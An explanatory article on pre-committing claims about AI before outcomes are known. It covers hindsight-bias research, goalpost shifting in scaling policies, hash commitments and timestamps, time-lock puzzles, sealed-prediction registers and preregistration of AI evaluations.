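# Fixing claims about AI before the outcome is known: preregistration, sealed tests, dated forecasts and advance safety commitments

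## Why claims about AI need to be fixed in advance

Pre-commitment means fixing a claim, a test plan or a promised action, in a form others can check, before anyone knows the outcome. In artificial intelligence (AI), it applies to statements about what a system can do, forecasts of how fast systems will improve, and companies' promises about what they will do if a system turns out to be dangerous.

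Suppose a company releases a language model and states that it "cannot meaningfully help" an untrained person carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. An outside group later runs a large trial in which 20% of volunteers complete the procedure without the model and 26% complete it with the model. Evaluators call this difference uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The company replies that six percentage points is not meaningful help. Its critics see the danger they had warned of. A third party sees what it had always assumed, that the model would help about as much as a decent textbook. All of them may be sincere, but none can be shown to be wrong, because nobody wrote down beforehand how many points would count as meaningful help.

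### Hindsight bias

One reason to fix claims in advance is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it as having been more predictable than it was and to misremember their own earlier forecasts. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the founding experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group was not told how the war ended. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence stating a different ending as fact for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage. Three of the four endings were false, so real knowledge of the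 war could not explain the result.

Students who had heard no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had heard that the British won put it at 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who had heard that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four episodes, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who had heard an ending rated it more likely than people who had heard none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed what readers thought important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the remark that the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

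Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who did not know the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points. This second experiment is the closest parallel to arguments over AI, which are very often about what somebody else should have foreseen.

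Unlike these students, those in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), the report version of a 1975 article, had made forecasts of their own that they could misremember. Before each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Afterwards the experimenters returned unannounced and asked the students to recall their probabilities and say which events they believed had occurred. For those events, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% when students were asked two weeks after the forecast and 84% when they were asked three to six months after it. For events they thought had not occurred, students showed only a weak tendency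 to remember lower probabilities, which chance could explain.

The students later reported that a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Their remembered forecasts contained almost no such surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth also tested students who had made no forecast before the trip and only reconstructed one afterwards. These students made much the same errors, so stating a forecast seems to do little to help people remember it accurately. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, a research centre within the CIA, later used the experiment to caution intelligence analysts, observing that they rarely appear very surprised by events.

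Later meta-analyses found a small to moderate average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of .17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The two results are close, since a correlation of .17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, so the average probably overstates the bias in a dispute about a model's test results.

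Replications of the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave 0.12. They had preregistered the study, meaning that they deposited a dated plan before they had data. The third attempt, from 2024, also failed to replicate the effect, but like Seda's it added a measure of depressive symptoms, and the two may not be independent. These results don't justify assuming a ten-point distortion in any given argument about AI. Written records are still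 worth keeping if the effect is smaller, because they take little effort and also help catch people who knowingly change their story.

### What a written record can correct

"Hindsight bias" covers at least three things: a distorted memory of one's forecast ("I said it would happen"), the impression that the outcome was necessary ("It had to happen") and the impression that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). *How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) separated the three in studies of political elections. The quoted phrases come from Roese and Vohs's 2012 review, *Hindsight Bias*.

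A written record fully corrects distorted memory, provided that somebody looks it up. If the company's safety lead wrote "10% chance of measurable uplift" in March, it no longer matters if she remembers in October that she thought the odds were about even.

A recorded forecast cannot disprove the impression that an outcome was inevitable. Someone can accept that the forecast was 10% and still believe that the outcome was bound to happen and the forecaster failed to see why. The impression that the outcome was foreseeable is only partly open to correction. A dated forecast can contradict a forecaster who later claims to have known all along, but it cannot contradict someone who made no forecast, or refute the charge that a competent forecaster would have done better. Nor should anyone expect correcting a person's memory to correct the other impressions, since Blank and colleagues found that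 memory distortion and the impression of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated.

Motive can also affect how foreseeable an outcome seems afterwards. Roese and Vohs suggest, as one way to reconcile conflicting results, that people who were in control when something went wrong tend to say they couldn't have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If the same holds for AI, a developer would tend to sincerely believe an accident was unforeseeable, and a critic would tend to sincerely believe it was obvious.

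Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about one exercise, "consider the opposite", in which people explain how an outcome that did not occur could have occurred. In one study, physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Guilbault and colleagues found no smaller effects in studies that tried to reduce the bias, but they pooled all kinds of remedies, so one of them could still work. Forecasters who write down reasons for each possible result, as well as a number, at least have a record to use in the exercise later.

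Some dated forecasts of AI progress already exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, cites forecasting contests run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests and experts underestimated it by more. Their dated answers show that, as a group, they did not expect the pace of progress, even though it may seem obvious now.

### Goalpost shifting

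Hindsight bias distorts what people think they expected. Goalpost shifting means changing, after results are in or close, what counts as meeting a claim, a threshold or a promise. The standard can move in several directions, and more than one side in the AI debate moves it.

Sceptics can dismiss a capability once a system has it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, was for decades a popular marker of machine intelligence. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes three current positions: language models have passed and so show signs of intelligence, they have passed but are not intelligent, or they have not passed. The second may be right, and holding it is goalpost shifting only for someone who used to accept the test. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's argument that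 most people in 1995, shown today's systems, would have called their intelligence humanlike. That is a guess about what people without our knowledge would have said, and Fischhoff's students got the same kind of judgement wrong in his third experiment.

Sometimes the standard for a claim was never fixed. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a psychometric profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, it could not be judged without data on the replacement of labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the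 details are open to dispute, but a speaker who says "AGI" without choosing a definition can choose one later.

People can later remember or describe a warning as stronger than it was. A researcher who wrote that a model "might give some help" to a malicious user may recall, after an incident, having predicted it. The Nixon study shows how easily this happens without any dishonesty. Opponents can exaggerate the same sentence into a prediction of catastrophe so that they can point out that no catastrophe came.

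Developers can relax a safety threshold. Many publish scaling policies, which tie safeguards to their models' capabilities, and later revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these policies commitment by commitment. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where developers had published an account of the revision, the account did not disclose 64% of the changes, or 30% if mentioning the general class of change counts as disclosure. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for research and development had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new text compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no multiple, but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Language models did much of the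 classification, and no second human checked it independently. Zhu draws no conclusions about the developers' motives.

Some of those revisions may have been wise. Fischhoff and Beyth themselves give a simple example of learning properly from an outcome. Someone who has drawn two red and two blue balls from an urn of unknown mixture draws a third blue one, and rightly concludes that blue was likelier than 50% all along. Roese and Vohs say that people should use such knowledge to make decisions about the present and future, but not to judge what someone should have known earlier. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on AGI, uses the image of false summits to argue that an ability that once seemed sufficient for "reasoning" or "creativity" may turn out not to be when it is reached, in which case it is too quick to complain that people "keep moving the goalposts".

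Changing a standard is legitimate if the revision states the old wording, the new wording and the reason, and if claims made under the old wording are still judged by it. But a developer that openly raises a threshold in the week its model crosses it has still moved the goalposts, even if the crossing exposed a badly designed test. The honest course is to report the crossing first and argue about the test afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments that had been weakened without clear justification, and noted that without change logs, observers can hardly tell whether a developer is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

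### Six requirements

Claims about what AI systems can do mostly rest on tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a system can or will do, whether by benchmark, expert probing or a trial with human volunteers. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or in what it can read during the test, so a high score may reflect recall instead of ability. Contamination is a real defect, but people can also use it as an excuse to dismiss results they dislike. A critic who raises it only after a high score, or a developer who looks for it only after an embarrassing one, is choosing the rules after seeing the result.

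A claim that nobody can quietly rewrite has to meet six requirements. One is a provable date, so that a stranger can check that the claim existed before the result. A date typed at the top of a web page is not enough. Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a policy document with changed text at the same address or under the same version label.

A claim fixed in advance needs to be worded precisely enough to check it against the result. The company in the hypothetical case, for example, could have predicted that its model would raise the completion rate of untrained volunteers by less than ten percentage points, and specified the model version, the procedure and the size of the trial.

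The record must also include every claim made. Someone who files twenty predictions and later presents only the three that came true has not shown any skill at forecasting, even if those three were reliably dated. The same problem arises when a laboratory runs an evaluation in five ways and reports only one.

Someone other than the claimant should keep the record of a claim. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so Zhu could read the list but couldn't check it. Zhu relied on Internet Archive copies for fourteen other documents.

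An independent judge has to decide whether the claim came true, even when it concerns plain facts. The students in the Nixon study frequently disagreed with each other, and with the press, about which events had taken place. The judge's interests matter even more when the claim uses a term like "meaningful help". Aguilera Briones argues that if a criterion's author profits from a particular verdict, this is relevant to whether the criterion is fit to be a public standard, though it does not make the criterion false.

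Finally, failure must have a consequence. A forecaster may face only a bad public score. A developer can adopt what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an if-then commitment, a protocol that triggers a specific response when a model reaches a capability threshold set beforehand. If the invented company had promised to withdraw its model at ten points of uplift, the model would have stayed on the market, because the trial found only six. Critics who thought ten points was too lenient would have had to object and give their own number before the trial began.

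## Proving when a claim was made: hashes, timestamps and time-locks

A developer can fix a claim in advance by publishing it on a site it doesn't control, but some claims have to stay secret for a while. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of these flaws were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but withholding them left outsiders with little means of checking the claim. The company published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of fifteen documents, each describing a flaw or containing a working exploit. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

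### Sealing a claim with a hash

Such a fingerprint is a hash commitment. Suppose a company preparing an uplift trial expects its model to raise the completion rate by six points, but doesn't want the trial staff to know. It writes "Uplift will be 6 percentage points" in a file and adds a long string of random characters. It then runs the file through SHA-256, a public function that turns any text into a hash of 64 characters, and publishes the hash. When the trial is over, the company publishes the file. Anyone can then run it through SHA-256 and check that the hash is the same.

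The company must not be able to change the text after publishing the hash, a property cryptographers call binding. Changing the 6 to a 9 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The older function SHA-1 no longer offers this protection. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Someone who can do that can publish a single hash that matches both files and later reveal whichever one suits them.

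The other property is hiding, which means that nobody can read the text early. The random string provides this. Without it, an outsider who guessed the form of the company's sentence could hash all 101 versions, from 0 to 100 points, in well under a second and see which one matched. If the company adds 32 random hexadecimal characters, each version has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible endings, far too many to try. A long technical document needs the string less, because nobody could guess its exact wording.

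Galileo in 1610 and Robert Hooke in 1676 similarly sealed discoveries by publishing them as anagrams, although the same letters can often spell more than one sentence.

### What supplies the date

A hash contains no date, so the author needs separate evidence of when it existed. The easiest option is to post the hash publicly, but the date is only as reliable as the platform that displays it and the readers or archives that keep copies. A more formal option is to send the hash to a trusted timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both, usually under a standard called RFC 3161. The service never sees the text, but readers have to trust that it doesn't backdate and that nobody has stolen its signing key. An author can also put the hash in a Bitcoin transaction. Changing it later would mean redoing the computation behind the block that contains it and every block since, so readers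 don't have to trust any single organisation. Bitcoin's block times can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a forecast about next year.

All of these methods prove only that the text existed by a certain time. That is enough for a forecast about an election, because the election date is public. But a company that tests its own model privately could run the test on Monday, seal a prediction on Tuesday when it already knows the result, and announce the result on Friday.

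A record in the researcher's own files is weaker evidence still. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of 32 language-model agents that exchange messages about whether a claim is true. Fukushima predicted that a group could no longer get stuck on the wrong answer once its agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources. Fukushima saved the prediction and the criteria for judging it in a file on 23 August 2026, before any group had run, and recorded the file's timestamp and SHA-256 hash in the project repository. Fukushima calls these "local records, not a third-party registry". Whoever controls a repository can set back a clock or rewrite the history, so readers have to trust the author about the date.

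This prediction failed. Over 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. The author's word about the date is therefore easy to believe, since people have no reason to backdate a wrong forecast. That reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts that come true, which are the ones people most want to prove they made in advance. For those, somebody else has to record the date and keep a copy, as registries of scientific studies do.

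PRML, an open-source format from 2026, is meant to provide this for AI evaluations. Before a test, the evaluator fills in a file with nine fields, including the metric, pass threshold and dataset. The software computes the file's SHA-256 hash and obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp, and it can also enter the hash in a public log called Rekor. The file's layout is fixed so that a stray space cannot change the hash. Anyone can later check the file offline, and the result is pass, fail or tampered.

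In a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, PRML's developer claims only that the format proves "the bar was locked first", not that the result is correct. The software cannot yet tie the locked file to evidence from the run itself. The documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, includes the same caution about timestamps, which applies to the project's own example. On 11 October 2026, the project fixed six pass marks for an evaluation of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text. The timestamp dates the pass marks, but readers must rely on the project's statement that the main run came afterwards.

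Such a tool does seem to be needed. PRML's developer read all 29 published case studies from a Singaporean testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only three. But almost no one has adopted PRML, and one assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may satisfy the firm's clients, but outsiders have no way to check it.

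PRML's developer has also loosened a commitment about the project's funding. The project was to stop seeking money unless an established testing framework adopted the format by 1 December 2026. In August the developer changed the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added other ways to pass, such as a single paid engagement. The page gives both the old and new tests and explains that the later date had to do with pending funding decisions.

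### Making sure the text opens

A forecaster who publishes a hash commitment can decline to reveal the text if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Time-lock encryption removes that option, because the text becomes readable whether or not the forecaster cooperates.

One could leave the key with a friend and ask for its release on a certain date, but the friend might lose it or leak it. *Time-lock encryption*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, asks whether a scheme could do without trusted parties altogether. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, had set out to encrypt a message so that nobody, not even the sender, could decrypt it until a set amount of time had passed. Their method relies on repeated squaring. The sender picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n, a starting number a and a count t. As *Time-lock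 puzzles* (2023) writes the formula, the sender hides the decryption key K by publishing

C = K + a^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To recover K, a solver squares a, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on t times. Each step needs the answer to the one before, so a thousand computers are barely faster than one.

The sender has a shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n = 5 × 11 = 55, a = 2 and t = 10, the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, keeps the remainder 24, and computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. To hide a key of 7, the sender publishes 7 + 16 = 23. Real puzzles use an n with hundreds of digits, which nobody should be able to factor.

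The method works only if nobody factors n or finds another shortcut, the sender keeps p and q secret, and someone does the squaring. The sender sets an amount of computing work rather than a date, and so has to guess how fast future machines will be. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle meant to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after about three and a half years of computing, and a team led by Simon Peffers solved it soon afterwards on specialised hardware. Rivest congratulated them both in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

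Threshold schemes can release a text on a set calendar date, but they require some trust in the organisations that hold the key. The author splits the key among, say, nine independent organisations, which all promise to release their shares on the agreed day. Any five shares are enough to rebuild the key, so five organisations could collude to read the text early. If five shut down before releasing their shares, nobody can ever read it. Authors also still need a timestamp for the encrypted file, because a time-lock doesn't prove when the text was written.

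### Sealing many claims and opening few

The main weakness of sealed predictions is selective opening, in which someone seals many predictions and later opens only the ones that came true. If N independent predictions each have probability p of coming true, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 50 predictions at 5% each, that is about 92%. The chance of at least two successes, which might pass for a track record, is about 72%. Fourteen such predictions are enough for a better than even chance of at least one success.

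Mutually exclusive predictions make this even easier. If a trial's result must be a whole number of points from 0 to 100, a company that seals one file for each possible result is certain to hold a correct forecast. Every hash would have a genuine date and match its text.

The remedy is a public register that numbers every entry, requires the author to open all of their entries by a stated date, and counts unopened entries as failures. Readers can then see, for example, that three successes came from fifty attempts, when luck alone would have produced two or three. The author has to name the register beforehand, because otherwise they could hide unwanted predictions in another one.

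*Sealed Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous developer George, proposes a web tool with some of these rules. A user enters a public premise, a secret claim and a reveal date. The tool publishes a SHA-256 hash of the claim combined with a random string, then automatically reveals the claim and the string on that date. George does not let users delete claims, to stop them from making many similar predictions and removing the failures, but someone with several accounts could still get round this. Users also have to trust George not to decrypt their claims early, because the tool does not use timed-release encryption, which George considers still too immature.

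Anthropic now keeps a much larger register for software flaws, which on 2 November listed 7,349 hashes, one for each finding it had reported or planned to report (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, gives an edited finding a new hash and a new entry, and leaves withdrawn and duplicate entries visible. When it discovered that many reported findings duplicated others, it lowered three of its published totals and explained why. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the finding stays hidden, so readers can count such entries but not examine them. The "date committed" also comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so a cautious reader would rely on the oldest independent copy of the page.

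A complete register matters more for some claims than for others. One genuine exploit is enough to prove that Mythos Preview can break into a web browser, however many attempts failed. Carlini and colleagues also reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Readers would need all 198 cases to check that figure, because fifteen hand-picked documents cannot establish a rate.

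### A public list of hashes in mathematics

In July 2026 the Ramanujan Machine group, based at the Technion in Haifa, used a list of hashes to record who had submitted which proof and when. *The Ramanujan Challenge for AI* (2026) set out ten problems about formulas for constants such as π. The group had proved eight of the formulas and kept the proofs encrypted, as the organisers of First Proof, an earlier set of research problems, had done with their answers. The other two were open conjectures. The group asked entrants not to post full solutions before the submission deadline of 23:59 UTC on 1 August. Ramanujan Machine (2026) published a table of about 160 rows, each with a submitter's name, a SHA-256 hash and a time. The group needed the times because it had promised to credit any proofs of the conjectures in order of submission.

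The table lets outsiders see irregularities that the organisers might otherwise have handled privately. A few hashes appear twice, so somebody submitted the same file again, and the last row is timed at 00:01:49 on 2 August, just after the deadline. The table may be incomplete, since *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) counted 228 submissions, more than the table lists. The organisers also took entries by email, which could explain some of the difference.

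Judging the entries was much harder than dating them. The submissions came to 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. After Sorani and colleagues set aside 39 older versions of later entries, 137 written proofs remained for the eight formulas. Human reviewers judged 54 correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. One entrant also proved one of the conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Only one person judged each part of a submission, because time and money were short. The AI graders the team tried agreed with the human verdict on only about two-thirds of the written proofs.

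### What a hash cannot prove

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their hashes prove nothing about what the files contain, and that the files "could be empty". Even a file that opens on time and matches its hash may contain only the sentence "AI progress will surprise people", which is too vague to be proved wrong. A precise forecast may predict something nobody doubted. And unless the author has committed to a single register, readers cannot tell whether the author also kept many others.

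## Preregistering an evaluation

Researchers preregister a study by depositing their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they see any data, which fixes both the contents and the date of their claim. Medical researchers have used a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000, and psychologists adopted the practice later. Preregistration is still unusual in AI. AI conferences and journals do not require it (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, *Reproducibility*, 2025). NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

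### What the plan fixes

Suppose the company from the uplift example also gives its model 100 written questions about the laboratory procedure, and promises extra safeguards if the model answers at least half of them correctly. The model gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and refuses to answer the other 40. If the company counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 40% and it doesn't have to add the safeguards. If it leaves refusals out, the score is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and it has to add them. Both rules are defensible, since the first measures what an ordinary user would get and the second comes closer to measuring the model's knowledge. The company therefore has to choose a rule before it sees the answers.

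Choices like this are called researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible decisions that someone can adjust until they get the result they want. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 of them. Some concern the model, such as its exact version, the sampling settings that control how random its answers are, and the limit on how much text it may produce. Others concern its tools and memory, the wording and order of the prompt, or the choice of tasks. After the run, researchers also decide how to extract an answer from the model's text, when to retry a failed response, which runs to exclude and which metric to report. Vaccaro's subject is behavioural experiments with AI agents as participants, but nearly all of these choices also come up when testing for a dangerous capability.

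The plan should also state what conclusion each result will support. A threshold isn't enough, because every estimate has a margin of error. With 1,000 volunteers in each group of the uplift trial, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference runs from about 2.3 to 9.7 points, which excludes both zero and ten. With 100 in each group, it runs from about −5.6 to 17.6 points and excludes neither. The company could then say it found no significant uplift, while critics could say the uplift might be 17 points. To prevent this, the plan could allow the company to claim "less than ten points" only if the whole interval is below ten, and require a larger trial if the interval includes ten.

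### One experiment in 2,430 versions

To find out how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. She calculated an index for each version that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls estimates towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning their estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

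A researcher could therefore report that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and cite a real experiment for each claim. They could also pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present that agreement as evidence that the finding is robust.

The range probably overstates how much a careful researcher could change the result, because each version uses only one question and most researchers would average over several. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences between models. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. The exercise shows that someone who searches through versions of a test can find almost any answer, but it doesn't measure how often people do this.

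Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. She replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because the expense of recruiting people used to discourage researchers from trying every variation. Horton and colleagues' argument is reasonable when anyone can rerun the experiment with other prompts, but published code reproduces only the version the researcher kept, and few reviewers will pay to explore the others. Outsiders often can't rerun tests of dangerous capabilities, because the questions are secret or the model is unreleased.

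### Disclosing pilot runs

Vaccaro proposes a template for these plans. Researchers give the exact model identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date they will access it, because a company can change a model without renaming it. They include the prompts word for word. If another language model will grade the answers, they also specify its version and instructions. Anyone who plans to check whether a result holds across several models or prompts has to list them all in advance and report every one, because results from three models are much weaker evidence if the study tested six and left out the three that failed.

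The template also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. Without this rule, a team could try fifteen prompts, find one that gives the desired result, register that prompt and then "confirm" the finding. Trying fifteen prompts is often legitimate, but readers should know about it. The plan can also include decisions that depend on a pilot if it states the rule for making them. For example, if pilot accuracy is above 90%, the team will switch to harder questions from a reserve set.

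Researchers confirm in the template that they have not begun collecting data, and readers have to take their word for it. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier. Registering a plan before the model exists would be more convincing, because no one could have tested the model yet.

### The record in medicine and psychology

Large heart disease trials found benefits less often after registration became standard. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only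 2 (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

Psychologists took up preregistration after a crisis over findings that did not hold up. When a large collaboration repeated 100 published studies, 97% of the originals had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees, before anyone knows the result, to publish the study. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. This large difference has more than one possible cause. Many of the registered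 reports were replications, and researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt. Registered reports also guarantee publication whatever the result, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fixing a plan.

A plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the finished paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals for outcome switching, in which authors drop registered outcomes or add new ones without saying so. They found problems in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each one, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

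Even advocates of preregistration can misstate what they preregistered. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that 86% of attempts to replicate a set of new findings had succeeded, and credited careful methods that included preregistration. Nature Human Behaviour retracted the paper in September 2024. The researchers, several of them prominent supporters of preregistration, had stated that their analyses were preregistered, but the ones behind the paper's main claim were not. They accepted that this statement was wrong and disputed the journal's other criticisms. The individual experiments did have registered plans, so a reader who saw the registrations could easily have assumed that they covered everything.

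### AI papers that count their failed predictions

Some AI researchers now report the result of every prediction they registered. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. They used part of their data to choose settings and form expectations. They then wrote down thirteen claims, with numerical limits and the wording they would use if a claim failed, and scored the remaining data once. Nine claims held, one held partly and three failed. One failed claim was that test scenarios would predict a model's behaviour better if whoever generated them could see the real questions. This improved the correlation by 0.22 in the first part of the data but changed it by −0.01 in the second. Without the second part, they would probably have published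 the improvement as a finding.

The tally doesn't cover everything in the paper. According to the abstract, models describe their own behaviour more flatteringly than that of AI agents in general, but readers learn only from a note in the appendix that the analysis behind this comparison was not preregistered. The finding may well be right, though it had an easier test than the preregistered ones.

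Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied why a small language model learns a grammatical rule during training and later stops following it. They registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They also registered seven falsifiers, results that would count decisively against a particular claim, and two of these occurred. One was that a lost rule could not be restored. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that adding enough examples of the rule to the training data would restore it, but no amount they tried did so. This led to one of the paper's main results, that such rules are easier to destroy than to restore.

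Li and Sreedhar decided in advance what would make a prediction unscorable, to guard against hiding failures among the eight they left unscored. They discarded one result that would have counted in their favour, because their change to the training data had also damaged unrelated abilities. Of the predictions they could score, 65% passed, which is 52% of all those they registered. Readers can work out both figures because the whole list is public.

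Both pairs of researchers kept their plans in their own code repositories, which has the same weakness as Fukushima's local record. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, has a more independent record because its plan is on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The paper also lists its departures from the plan. However, it states only that the plan was registered before the preprint, which doesn't show whether the plan was written before the data were collected. Readers most need to know the order of those two steps.

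### Protocols and official guidance

Several groups have tried to make this kind of planning routine. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the results. At the end of the third phase, evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. In the final phase, they add their report and explain every departure from the plan. The protocol is meant especially for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, still listed *PREP-Eval* as a manuscript under review.

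In this protocol, evaluators run pilots after registration, whereas Vaccaro wants researchers to use the plan to report any pilots they have already run. Carro and colleagues also let evaluators adjust the analysis after a first look at the full data. This can be sensible, for instance if a file is corrupted, but it gives evaluators the freedom that preregistration is supposed to remove, so it matters a great deal that they explain any departures from the plan. An evaluator who changes the main metric at this stage should report the original metric too.

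Governments have begun to issue guidance as well. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide to automated tests of language models, in which software or another model grades the answers. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, completed the guide in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators planning, reviewing and approving their experiments, and even drafting the report of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

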